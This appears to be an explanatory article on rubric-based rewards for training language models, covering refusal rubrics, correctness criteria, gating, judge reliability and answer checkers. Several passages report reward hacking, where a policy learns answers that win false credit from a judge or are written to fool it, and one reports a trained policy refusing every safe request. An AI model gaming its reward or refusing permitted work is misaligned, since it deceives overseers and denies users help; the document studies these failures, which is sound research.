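# Using rubric-based rewards to grade correctness: how rubrics for style and behaviour are adapted, how reliable they become, and where gold labels are missing

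## What is a rubric-based reward, and what was it first used to grade?

A rubric-based reward is a number that scores a language model's answer during training. A second model judges the answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric, and its verdicts determine the score. The term comes from education, where a rubric is a scoring guide that lists which aspects of a piece of work to assess and describes better and worse work. Developers of language models first used rubrics to grade the manner of an answer, such as whether a refusal was polite or whether a reply kept to the format the user had asked for. They now also use them to grade whether calculations, proofs and factual claims are correct.

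### From one score to a list of criteria

Reinforcement learning comes late in training a language model, after the model has learned to produce fluent text and, usually, to imitate example conversations. The model, which researchers call the policy, writes answers to a set of prompts. Each answer gets a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward is the algorithm's only information about what the developers want, so what the model learns depends on how answers are scored.

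For chat assistants, the reward has mostly come from human comparisons. People look at two or more answers to the same prompt and say which is better, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) say this method usually uses at least tens of thousands of human labels, and they point out that nobody can read that many comparisons and say what they train a model to do.

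*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes two practical problems from work at OpenAI. In the first, some annotators ranking replies to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. In the second, the annotators did nothing wrong, but only a third of the data for safe requests included a low-ranked answer that would teach the reward model not to favour refusals. The first policy trained on that data refused every safe request in the evaluation set, and the developers discovered this only after the training run had finished.

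Scores can also come from a judge, a general-purpose language model that receives an answer and a prompt asking how good the answer is. The judge needs no training on comparisons. But if the prompt is only "rate this answer", the standard for grading is left unstated, and *The Rules of the Game*, a May 2026 survey by Liu, Jin and colleagues, lists unreliable and inconsistent verdicts among the results. A rubric gives the judge an explicit standard, and a developer who dislikes the outcome can edit a line of text instead of collecting new data.

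### Computing the reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the calculation in a form that covers both virtues and faults. Each prompt has its own rubric. Criterion *k* has a weight *w<sub>k</sub>*, positive if it describes something desirable and negative if it describes something undesirable. The judge reads the prompt, the answer and the whole list, and returns for each criterion a short explanation and a verdict *g<sub>k</sub>*, which is 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. The reward is then

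$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The score is the total weight of the virtues the answer has and the faults it avoids, divided by the total weight of all criteria, with every weight treated as positive, so it lies between 0 and 1. For a negative criterion, the judge reports only whether the fault is present, and the formula gives credit if it is absent. A criterion with several parts counts as met only if every part is met, unless its wording marks the parts as examples ("such as", "including").

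The four criteria below are for grading a response to a request that the policy should refuse. They follow the list that Mu and colleagues used for refusals. The weights are illustrative and add up to 10.

| Reply | Short apology (+1) | Clear statement that it cannot help (+4) | Judgmental language (−2) | Supplies some of what was asked (−3) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises briefly and declines | yes | yes | no | no | 10/10 = 1.0 |
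| Calls the request reprehensible and declines | no | yes | yes | no | 7/10 = 0.7 |
| Changes the subject | no | no | no | no | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| Apologises, then gives part of the instructions | yes | no | no | yes | 3/10 = 0.3 |

The scolding refusal earns 4 points for declining and 3 for withholding the instructions. It doesn't earn the 1 point for an apology or the 2 points for a civil tone.

Mahmoud and colleagues train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which draws several answers to the same prompt (16 in their runs) and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The average reward of the four replies here is 0.625, so an update would make the first two kinds of reply more likely and the other two less likely.

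The reply in the third row changes the subject and does nothing useful, but it still gets half the marks because it commits neither of the listed faults. Mu and colleagues had a separate item for replies that do not follow from the conversation, such as a sudden question about pizza. Adding that item with a weight of −5 lowers this reply's score to 5 points out of 15, or 0.33. It also raises the score of the reply that hands over the instructions from 0.3 to 0.53, because that reply avoids the new fault. So a score from a weighted rubric means little unless you know what else is on the list, and several small successes can hide a serious failure.

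Liu and colleagues describe other ways to combine verdicts: a plain average, a weighted average in which each criterion can earn any score from 0 to 1, and a shortcut in which the judge reads the entire rubric and gives one overall score. The shortcut can take less compute, but it doesn't show which criterion made the difference. A judge can also use a rubric without giving a score. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a rubric that the judge uses only to pick the better of two replies to an abusive request. It checks for a firm but polite refusal, no repetition of slurs, a respectful redirection where one fits, and brevity.

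### Holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, sort rubrics into three kinds by how finely they divide the judgment. With a holistic rubric, the grader gives one overall verdict, such as rating how good a refusal is from 1 to 7. With an analytic rubric, the grader scores several dimensions, such as clarity and tone, each on its own scale. In an atomic rubric, every criterion is a yes-or-no statement, like the four in the table above. The boundaries are a matter of convention. Liu and colleagues recognise only the holistic and analytic kinds, and Chen and colleagues regard the holistic kind as more of a forerunner than a proper rubric.

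The argument for atomic rubrics is that, as Mu and colleagues observed, language models classify more accurately when the task is narrow, such as checking whether a text contains an apology, than when they must rate a reply against a long policy. Accuracy still depended heavily on the size of the judge. On individual yes-or-no items, their largest grader agreed with the researchers' own labels 94% of the time on average, and their smallest 44%, which is no better than guessing. The team had also used those labels to tune the grader's prompts, so the 94% may be somewhat too high.

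To use atomic criteria, someone has to know in advance what to list. This is easy for a refusal, but Mu and colleagues expected explicit rules to be harder to write for something like a high-quality essay.

### Where the method came from

Rubric-based rewards descend from written principles that affected the reward only indirectly. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues developed at Anthropic in 2022, people wrote roughly ten principles in plain language. In the first stage, the model used these principles to criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then trained on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. Those choices, combined with human judgments of helpfulness, were used to train a preference model, which supplied the reward for training the policy.

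Mu and colleagues objected that a principle such as choosing the less harmful response leaves the model a great deal of discretion about what counts as harmful. Their rule-based rewards removed the intermediate step and much of the discretion. The grader estimates, for each yes-or-no statement, the probability that it is true of the answer. A simple weighted sum of those probabilities is then added to the score of an ordinary reward model that knows only about helpfulness:

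$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where *φ<sub>i</sub>* is mostly the probability of statement *i*, along with a few features that combine several statements. The team did not choose the weights by hand in its main runs. For each prompt it generated four replies of known quality, for instance one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one that contained the forbidden content, and then fitted the weights so that the total reward put them in the right order. With so few weights to fit, this takes minutes on a laptop.

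In a blind evaluation by researchers, the model trained on human safety data produced no unsafe replies, but it avoided refusing safe requests only 85% of the time. The model trained with rule-based rewards, which allowed finer control, scored 97% on both measures. The evaluation was small, with 70 requests that called for refusal and 283 that did not, and the evaluators belonged to the team and knew the content policy well. The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards* reports OpenAI's statement that it had used such rewards in its safety work since the launch of GPT-4.

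Those rules applied to whole classes of request. The next step was to write a separate list for every prompt. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) extracts a checklist from each instruction. If a user asks for a product description in French, under 100 words, with no mention of price, each demand becomes an item. A small program can check the word limit while a judge handles the rest. The method was tested on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that already followed instructions well, and was the only one of those compared that improved results on all five benchmarks. The gains were moderate, such as 6 points on InFoBench, a test of instruction following, and 3 points in win rate on Arena-Hard. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), the method used direct preference optimization, which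 learns from pairs of better and worse answers, rather than GRPO, which other methods in this family use.

### The separate road for mathematics and code

While developers increasingly used rubrics to train behaviour, they trained models on mathematics and programming using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program sets the reward by comparing the final answer with a reference answer that the developers supply, or by running the code against tests. The method suits problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Its reward is also much harder to dispute than one based on a judge's opinion of quality. Mahmoud and colleagues describe RLVR as highly effective in both fields.

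For a time, RLVR was used where answers are right or wrong, and rubrics where they are only better or worse. Many questions don't fit neatly into either category. A mathematical proof is valid or invalid, but it has no final number to compare. An answer to a medical question may contain a dozen claims, each true or false, that no program can check by running them. Researchers began to write rubrics for such material. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, while Rubrics as Rewards uses a language model to draft a list of criteria for each question. The open question is whether the kind of rubric that recognises a polite refusal can also recognise a correct answer.

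This method may not extend to grading correctness. Mu and colleagues said they had applied it where the desired behaviour breaks down into explicit statements that are easy to judge. A judge can find an apology by reading the reply, but checking whether a dose is safe or a lemma is true may require knowledge that the reply doesn't contain. Mu and colleagues did include an item for a complete and accurate response, but for safe requests they relied on the ordinary reward model to preserve capability and used the rules to discourage needless refusals and other easily detected faults.

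Testing whether a judge can do this requires verdicts more trustworthy than the judge's own, called gold labels. Mu and colleagues made theirs by hand, marking each statement true or false for 518 replies. For correctness, a gold label might be a physician's ruling that a stated dose is right, and in other fields it can be a formal proof or an observed outcome. Agreement among strong models is weaker evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues check their training judges against a panel of three leading models, but state that the panel is not ground truth.

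A judge can make two kinds of error when measured against a gold label. A false positive gives credit for something wrong, as when an answer recommends ten times the proper dose and the judge marks "states the correct dose" as met. A false negative denies credit for something right, as when the reference answer is 1/2, the policy writes 0.5, and the judge marks it wrong. In training, the two errors don't cancel out as they roughly might in an exam, because the policy can learn to produce answers that repeatedly get false positives. This is one form of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure.

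## What must change before a style rubric can grade correctness?

Consider a school physics problem. A 2 kW heater warms 2 kg of water from 20 to 100 °C. How long does it take? The energy needed is the mass *m* times the specific heat *c* of water (about 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree) times the temperature rise Δ*T*. Dividing that by the power *P* gives the time:

$$t = \frac{m\,c\,\Delta T}{P} = \frac{2 \times 4186 \times 80}{2000} \approx 335\ \text{s}$$

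A developer who is used to grading style might write a ten-point rubric for the answer: it states the formula (2 points), gives units (1), mentions the assumption that no heat escapes (1), is clearly set out (1) and gives a heating time (5). Suppose the policy writes a tidy solution with the right formula but misplaces the decimal point in the last division and reports 3,350 s, nearly an hour. That answer meets all five criteria and earns the full reward of 1.0, because the five-point criterion accepts any heating time.

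To repair this rubric, the developer has to write the correct time into the last criterion, give the judge a way to check the work, and choose a scoring rule that prevents good presentation from making up for a wrong result. Such a rule, called a gate, withholds or caps the reward when an essential criterion fails. The table scores four answers under the original rubric, under one that includes the correct time, and under one that also has a gate on the time.

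| Answer | "Gives a heating time" | "Gives a time of about 335 s" | Same criterion, with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear working, 335 s | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Only the figure "335 s" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clear working, 3,350 s | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Clear working, no final figure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The answer that gives just the figure earns points only for the time and its unit. Without a gate, it scores only 0.1 higher than a well-presented answer that is wrong by a factor of ten.

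### Writing the right answer into the criterion

An answer meets a presence criterion, such as "Gives a heating time", by containing something of the right kind, even if it is wrong. This is often enough for behaviour, because a reply that contains an apology has apologised, whatever else it says. To grade correctness, the criterion must also specify which values and formats to accept: "The final heating time is between 330 and 340 s. Accept the same time in other units, such as 5 min 35 s or 0.093 h. Do not accept a number without a unit." The share of a rubric's weight given to presence criteria becomes important once a model trains against the rubric.

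The range allows for differences in rounding. Textbooks round the specific heat of water to values between 4,180 and 4,200, so careful solvers will get anything from 334 to 336 s, or either 330 or 340 s if they round to two figures. A tighter range would make the judge reject correct work, while a range of 10% either way would accept 314 s, which comes from using a temperature rise of 75 degrees instead of 80. The formula criterion needs similar treatment, because "states the formula" also checks only whether something is present. The clarity criterion can stay as it was.

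Numerical answers are easy to grade, but for answers in words, someone has to decide what counts as the same answer. *Judging the Judges* (2024) gives human graders three rules for this. "December" is wrong if the reference answer is "December 20". "December 20, in Paris" is right as long as the extra detail is not false. Extra words around a right answer do not count against it. Graders who feel they don't know enough to decide mark the answer "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect", and someone reviews it.

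Leaving out such rules produces disagreements that look like errors by the judge. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on legal questions with official answers, a judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of verdicts. The judge rejected an answer that the humans accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted one that they rejected in 0.9%. It therefore refused about 15% of the right answers. The paper's example of such a refusal is an answer that fits the facts but is underspecified. The judge would have been right to refuse it under the "December 20" rule, so some of the 15% may come from a missing rule.

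*Climate Finance Bench* (2025) has a similar problem separating "correct" from "incomplete" answers. Three judge setups, two with the small Llama 3.1 8B and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received the gold answer and labelled 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. On a strict count, they agreed with 50%, 54% and 69% of the human labels. On a lenient count that also accepted "incomplete", agreement was between 82% and 84% for all three. Even with the gold answer, the judges differed from people over how much of it a response had to contain.

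### Producing the criteria from reference answers

Writing criteria like these by hand for thousands of questions is expensive. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write them instead. The model is given a question and a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion must be self-contained, so that a non-expert can apply it without looking anything up. This requirement puts the facts from the reference answer into the criteria, where the judge needs them because it does not see the reference.

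Every criterion also gets a category: essential for critical facts or safety checks, important for key reasoning, optional for added depth or style, or pitfall for mistakes to avoid. The team made about 20,000 rubrics for medicine with GPT-4o and about 20,000 for science with o3-mini. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria each, close to the minimum.

One medical question gives a patient's weight and blood values and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. An essential criterion requires a clear recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents (mEq). This criterion grades correctness, as in the heating example, but "about" leaves the judge to decide how close the answer must be. Another criterion requires the steps that lead to the full calculated amount of 780 mEq, and a third requires the reason for giving only part of it at first.

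A criterion can be specific and self-contained and still be worthless if the model that wrote it was guessing. In one example from the science set, the question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, with a further request for examples of how "immulcifiers" (apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence saying that ethanol is the better solvent. The rubric has seven criteria, so most of them have no support in the reference, and one rewards the policy for explaining how immulcifiers work.

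Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. Explicit aggregation takes a weighted average of yes-or-no verdicts, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. The team reworded the pitfalls so that avoiding the mistake earns credit. If the only criterion is whether the final answer matches a known one, explicit aggregation reduces to RLVR. In implicit aggregation, the judge gives the response one rating from 1 to 10 based on the whole rubric.

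The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, trained for 300 steps with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with training on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating, it improved the score by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of four general criteria for all prompts did worse than the tailored rubrics. One of the four was that the response "contains correct information", which gives the judge no specific fact to check.

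A separate experiment on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations shows where the gain comes from:

| How the policy was trained | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge rates it against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9% |

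Giving the judge a reference answer improves on the plain rating by 7.8 points, and giving it a rubric written without a reference improves on it by 8.1. A rubric written from the reference adds 12.0 points, so the gains from references and rubrics overlap considerably. The 0.3-point difference between the first two gains doesn't support the paper's claim that even the weakest rubric variant clearly beats comparison with a reference. Access to the reference affected rubric quality more than the choice of model to write the rubric. Without references, rubrics by seven-billion-parameter Qwen and GPT-4o led to scores of 31.9% and 34.2%, and rubrics by the other models tested led to scores within or slightly below that range.

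These gains may not all reflect correctness. HealthBench is graded by rubric, and its criteria cover communication and completeness as well as accuracy, so a policy trained on rubrics has an advantage in the format. In an ablation, training on essential criteria alone scored 34.9%, against 37.2% for the full rubric, as one would expect if the test rewards breadth. Removing the category labels raised the score to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. GPQA-Diamond is better evidence because its multiple-choice answers are either right or wrong, but the 7% gain there is relative, so it amounts to less than seven percentage points.

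Rubrics also make the size of the judge matter less. The team took about 3,000 answers that clinicians had approved, had a model write a worse version of each, and measured how often judges of various sizes scored the original higher. Every judge did so more often with a rubric, and the small ones improved most. In training, replacing plain ratings with a rubric raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen judge and from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, so the gains were uneven. Some of the worsened answers were merely vaguer, less organised or less kind, so the first experiment doesn't measure only how well judges spot false statements.

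### Giving the judge something to check against

Putting the correct value in a criterion is possible only if someone knows that value. Otherwise the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) examined how far that knowledge can be trusted. They built BFF-Bench, a benchmark of business and finance questions, and collected expert verdicts on 1,200 answers by language models. One question in their published data calls for a comparison of the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting an ownership stake, so there is no final number to match. Without a reference answer, judges agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer correctly themselves. Giving the judges an expert-written reference removed most of the problem.

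In the heating problem, a judge prone to the same decimal slip will also calculate 3,350 s and mark the wrong answer correct. This especially affects training, because the questions worth training on are those the policy often gets wrong, and a judge of similar ability will get many of them wrong too.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows mathematically that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no method of correcting the judge's bias with expert (gold) labels can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. For example, an evaluation that would take 1,000 expert verdicts without a judge still takes at least 500 with one. The ProofBench comparison of judge contexts addresses what else the judge should see when grading proofs, where a reference solution may be only one of several valid routes.

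One change is to let the judge read the document from which the question came. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) at Los Alamos National Laboratory did this with roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents from a US government collection. A large model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each document and wrote questions, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. Each criterion lists its required elements, expected keywords and a method of verification. During training, the policy sees only the question, while a smaller judge, GPT-OSS-20B, sees the question, the answer, the rubric and the source passage. The policy therefore can't copy from the passage, and the judge doesn't have to know the subject.

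Trained this way, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised its score on held-out questions from 26.1% to 71.7%. Supervised training on question-and-answer pairs from the same documents reached 41.8%. The judge that supplied the training reward also graded this test, and the researchers had no human check on its verdicts, so they acknowledge that the policy may partly have learned to please that judge. The outside tests are safer evidence:

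| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.2% | 32.3% |

The gains are largest in science, but the untrained model did no better than chance on GPQA's four-option questions. Some of the improvement may come from learning to reason through to a definite choice. All the figures come from a single training run. Bhattarai and colleagues also say that the method has yet to be tested directly on calculation, with criteria for setting up the equation, arithmetic, units and checking the final answer. The heating rubric would suit that test.

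A judge given a source text can check whether an answer is faithful to it, but a faithful answer can still be wrong. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that retrieves policy passages and uses them to answer students' questions. The judge, GPT-5.4, received the same passages and scored answers from 0 to 2 for groundedness and for correctness. The researchers measured its agreement with human raters using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.400 for groundedness but only 0.144 for correctness, where the judge gave higher scores than the humans (1.44 on average against 1.24). A likely reason is that an answer can closely follow a retrieved passage that is the wrong one or leaves out an exception. The test was small and used answers from one weak chatbot model.

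**The judge's own solution.** When there is neither a reference nor a source, the judge can attempt the problem itself before grading the answers. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a family of judges that do this for reasoning tasks. Each judge picks the better of two answers, after first classifying the task as chat or reasoning. For a chat task, it writes and justifies a weighted rubric, then compares the answers criterion by criterion. For a reasoning task, such as mathematics, code or multi-step deduction, it solves the problem instead of writing a rubric, then compares both answers with its own solution.

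The training has two stages. The model first imitates about 8,700 written judgments by stronger models. It then goes through reinforcement learning on pairs with a known preference, with a reward of +1 for picking the preferred answer and −1 otherwise. The team tested the parts on RewardBench, a standard collection of such pairs, starting from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters:

| Version | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
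|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| With rubrics | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| With rubrics and sorting by task type | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Full RM-R1, with imitation stage | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Adding rubrics improved chat and safety by about a point each and left reasoning unchanged. Adding the sorting step, which explicitly tells the model to solve reasoning problems first, raised reasoning by 2.1 points. These differences are small and come from one benchmark, but they fit the idea that a self-written rubric helps a model judge the manner of a response and helps little in deciding whether a derivation is right. On RM-Bench, a similar benchmark, the best RM-R1 model reached 91.8% in mathematics and 74.1% in code, up from previous bests of 73% and 63%.

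RM-R1's approach is weakest on factual questions, which the sorting instructions place under chat. In a worked case about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, RM-R1 wrote a rubric with 40% for accuracy, 30% for comprehensiveness, 20% for clarity and 10% for helpfulness. Giving accuracy the most weight is sensible, but the rubric contains no facts to check answers against. The judge then marked one answer down for listing vision loss, on the grounds that it is not a typical symptom. That objection is doubtful, because retinal damage is a well-known complication of the disease and can cause loss of sight. A reference answer would have given the judge a more reliable basis for checking symptoms than what it learned in training.

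The rubric needs **a program** for arithmetic and matching, which programs do more reliably than language models. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work this way for questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, a language model only copies that value from the answer, and a program compares it with the target. The programs can compare text, mathematical expressions, times, lists and positions in an image, so one of them can recognise that 2/3 equals 4/6. A judge scores the criteria that need interpretation as 0, 0.5 or 1. About 61% of the criteria in the paper's data could go to a program.

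The model that copies out the answer's final value isn't shown the target. If it knew that the target was 335 s, it might report 335 for an answer that never commits to a figure. The criterion still includes the target value, but the model reading the answer doesn't always need to see it. In the heating problem, the model would extract "3,350 s", and a short program would convert the units and test whether the result lies between 330 and 340 s.

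Yu and colleagues measured this risk with 1,000 deliberately bad answers. The figures below are rates of false credit on three kinds of them:

| Setup | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and image hidden, program compares | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Target visible | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

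Accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95% in every setup, so a test using only those answers would have missed the difference between them. Other answers were written to fool the judge, using tricks such as a pile of symbols with the claim that it simplifies to the required result. Even the best setup gave false credit to 18% of these. Language models produced and checked the audit's labels, so the percentages do not measure agreement with human experts.

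RM-R1 has no reference answer, so it has to work out its own solution as the best available standard. Yu and colleagues give their judge a reference answer and hide the image, partly to stop the judge from solving the problem. When a reference answer is available, a judge that also solves the problem may introduce errors by filling in an answer that the policy never gave.

### Putting a gate on the result

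The bicarbonate rubric shows how little a serious error can lower a weighted average. Its two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall total 5.3 points under the explicit weights. An answer that recommends 1,500 mEq instead of 150 but meets every other criterion loses 1.0 point and scores 0.81. Gunjal and colleagues instruct the rubric writer to treat a response as invalid if it misses an essential criterion, but the weighted average does not enforce this. Implicit aggregation could be stricter, since the judge can give a dangerous answer a 1, but the judge's prompt only includes instructions to consider the criteria holistically and to give lower scores for multiple violations.

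Giving the time more weight would only partly fix the heating rubric. If the time counted for 15 points out of 20 instead of 5 out of 10, the tidy but wrong answer of 3,350 s would still earn 0.25. A gate multiplies the weighted average by the verdict on the essential criterion, here the time, so any answer with the wrong time scores zero.

Yu and colleagues use a more elaborate gate. Their criteria are either essential or additional, with weights from 1 to 3. The reward is zero if the answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or earns only partial credit on two or more. A second gate sets the reward to zero for repetition loops and for mixing languages. An answer that passes both gates receives the weighted sum of all its criteria, so the additional criteria can help rank acceptable answers but can't raise the reward of a failed one.

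They compared the complete method with RLVR by training a Qwen vision-language model on three collections of data and averaging its scores over 15 benchmarks. The average was higher with the complete method than with RLVR on all three collections, rising from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. The model scored 73.5 before this training. For each run, the team reported the saved version with the best average on those same benchmarks, which inflates both methods' scores. The complete method also changes the criteria, programs, hidden targets and gate together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's contribution.

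A gate removes partial credit for wrong answers. If every answer in a GRPO group gets the time wrong, a gated rubric gives all of them zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. A plain weighted sum would still separate an answer with the right formula and a decimal slip from one that adds the temperatures together. Bhattarai and colleagues make this argument for partial credit, since most answers are imperfect early in training and a finer scale lets the algorithm rank them. The heating rubric can produce 11 different scores as a weighted sum. With a gate it can produce only 7, and every wrong answer gets zero.

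The finer scale can also reinforce wrong answers. Suppose four wrong answers score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 because they differ in presentation. Their average is 0.3, so the update makes the best-presented one more likely. Partial credit helps when it rewards progress towards the solution, such as two points for the right formula, rather than clarity.

A gate also makes the reward more sensitive to mistakes by the judge. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, averaging reduces their variance by a factor

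$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

which they call the effective number of criteria. For the heating rubric it is 100/32, or about 3.1, so five criteria with these weights average out noise about as well as three equal ones. Errors that the judge makes consistently do not average out. With a gate, a single verdict can decide everything. If the judge fails to recognise 5 min 35 s as 335 s, a perfect answer drops to 0.5 under the weighted sum and to 0 under the gate. The trained judge that Yu and colleagues use agrees with the majority of several leading models on 95.0% of individual criteria, but gets every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers.

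Their rule for rescaling scores within a group helps in some cases. If all answers fall short of the threshold on a criterion but by different amounts, the rule spreads their scores between 0 and 0.5. By their formulas, the nearest miss gets exactly 0.5, which counts as partial credit and passes the gate if the other essential criteria are fully met. This works for a criterion measured by degree, such as how closely a transcription matches the original. If every answer receives the same failing score, as with a right-or-wrong check on the heating time, they all stay at zero.

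The last problem arises when the reference answer is wrong. Suppose someone typed 353 s instead of 335 s into the key. A perfect solution would still score 0.5 under the weighted sum, which is more than a poor one, but it would score 0 under the gate. An isolated typo mostly wastes the question, since few answers will match it. A systematic error is worse, because the policy can learn to reproduce it and receive the full reward.

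One informal audit suggests that such errors are not rare. The blogger theagenticanalyst reports in *finance ai benchmarks are misleading* that 2.2% of the published answers in the finance benchmark FinRetrieval are wrong, mostly because of transposed digits and similar slips. The blogger also found problems in 12% of the public questions in another finance benchmark, BigFinanceBench, including reference answers that contradicted their own inputs.

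Yu and colleagues have the rubric writer confirm that the reference answer passes every essential criterion before the rubric is used. This catches criteria that don't fit the reference answer, but it doesn't catch errors in the reference answer itself, because the rubric was written from it. If the reference answer may be wrong, a developer can reduce the reward instead of removing it, for example by multiplying the score of any answer that fails the time criterion by 0.4. The tidy answer of 3,350 s would then get 0.2, and so would a correct solution marked wrong because of a typo in the reference answer.

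## If the final answer can be checked, what does a rubric add?

A developer can use an answer checker to decide whether 335 s is the right heating time, without a judge or a list of criteria. An answer checker is a program or model that only compares the final answer with the reference, as in RLVR. Checkers take little compute, and nobody has to write a rubric for each question. Whether a rubric is worth adding therefore depends on which mistakes checkers make and which errors in a response they cannot detect.

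### Checking answers with rules

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes code for a checker that is about as simple as possible. It takes the last answer that the policy put in a LaTeX box or, if there is no box, whatever follows "final answer:" or "answer:". It then removes the surrounding spaces and gives 1 if the string is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, so "0.5" fails against "1/2". The search pattern also stops at curly braces, so it misses boxed LaTeX fractions, which contain them.

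The same listing adds a bonus for format. The policy gets 0.2 if its response contains the word "Step" or "Therefore", and 0.3 if it gives a final answer of any kind. Both criteria check only whether something is present, so a response with a wrong answer can get the full 0.5.

Better programs interpret the mathematics before comparing answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared three commonly used answer-checking programs. The one in the VERL training library mostly matches strings, while those from the Qwen team and Hugging Face interpret LaTeX and can recognise many equivalent expressions. The test used 8,000 answers to questions from four training sets. GPT-4o labelled each answer as matching the reference or not, and two people who checked 1,000 such labels agreed with it closely (a kappa of 0.93).

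When the programs accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time. But they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and up to 22% on Skywork-OR1, a harder collection. On general science questions, the Hugging Face program recognised only 47% of correct answers. Typical errors are rejections of equivalent answers in a different form, such as 90° for 0.5π or 180 minutes for 3 hours. The error rate was also higher for more capable policies, because stronger models solve questions whose answers are harder to compare.

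*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of equivalent answers that a checking program failed to match. They come from graduate-level problems, where the answer may be a matrix, a set or a piecewise function. Hugging Face's math-verify program failed to match −4*ni* with −4*in*. It also rejected a probability density with its factors in a different order, and an infinite product that used *m* instead of *n* as its index.

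### Checking answers with a model

A language model can handle such differences. Huang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck only the answers that the program rejects. This hybrid raised recall, the share of correct answers that it accepts, by about 3 points. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, stayed above 98%.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a set of mostly competition problems. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with the program alone and to 57.3% with the hybrid, which took about 26% more training time. On general science questions, the hybrid's advantage was 3.6 points.

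Aggarwal and colleagues built a benchmark, Principia VerifyBench, from cases where the two kinds of checker disagree. They started with 200 answers: 100 that math-verify accepted and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, rejected, and 100 where the verdicts were reversed. Two people judged each answer, and the benchmark keeps the 168 on which they agreed. o3 was right in 94.05% of these cases and math-verify in the other 5.95%. Because the benchmark includes only disagreements, these figures don't show how often math-verify fails in ordinary use.

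The published precision and recall imply that math-verify accepted 93 of the answers, only 5 of which matched the reference. So a rule-based checker can also accept wrong answers when the answers are complex, which rarely happened in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

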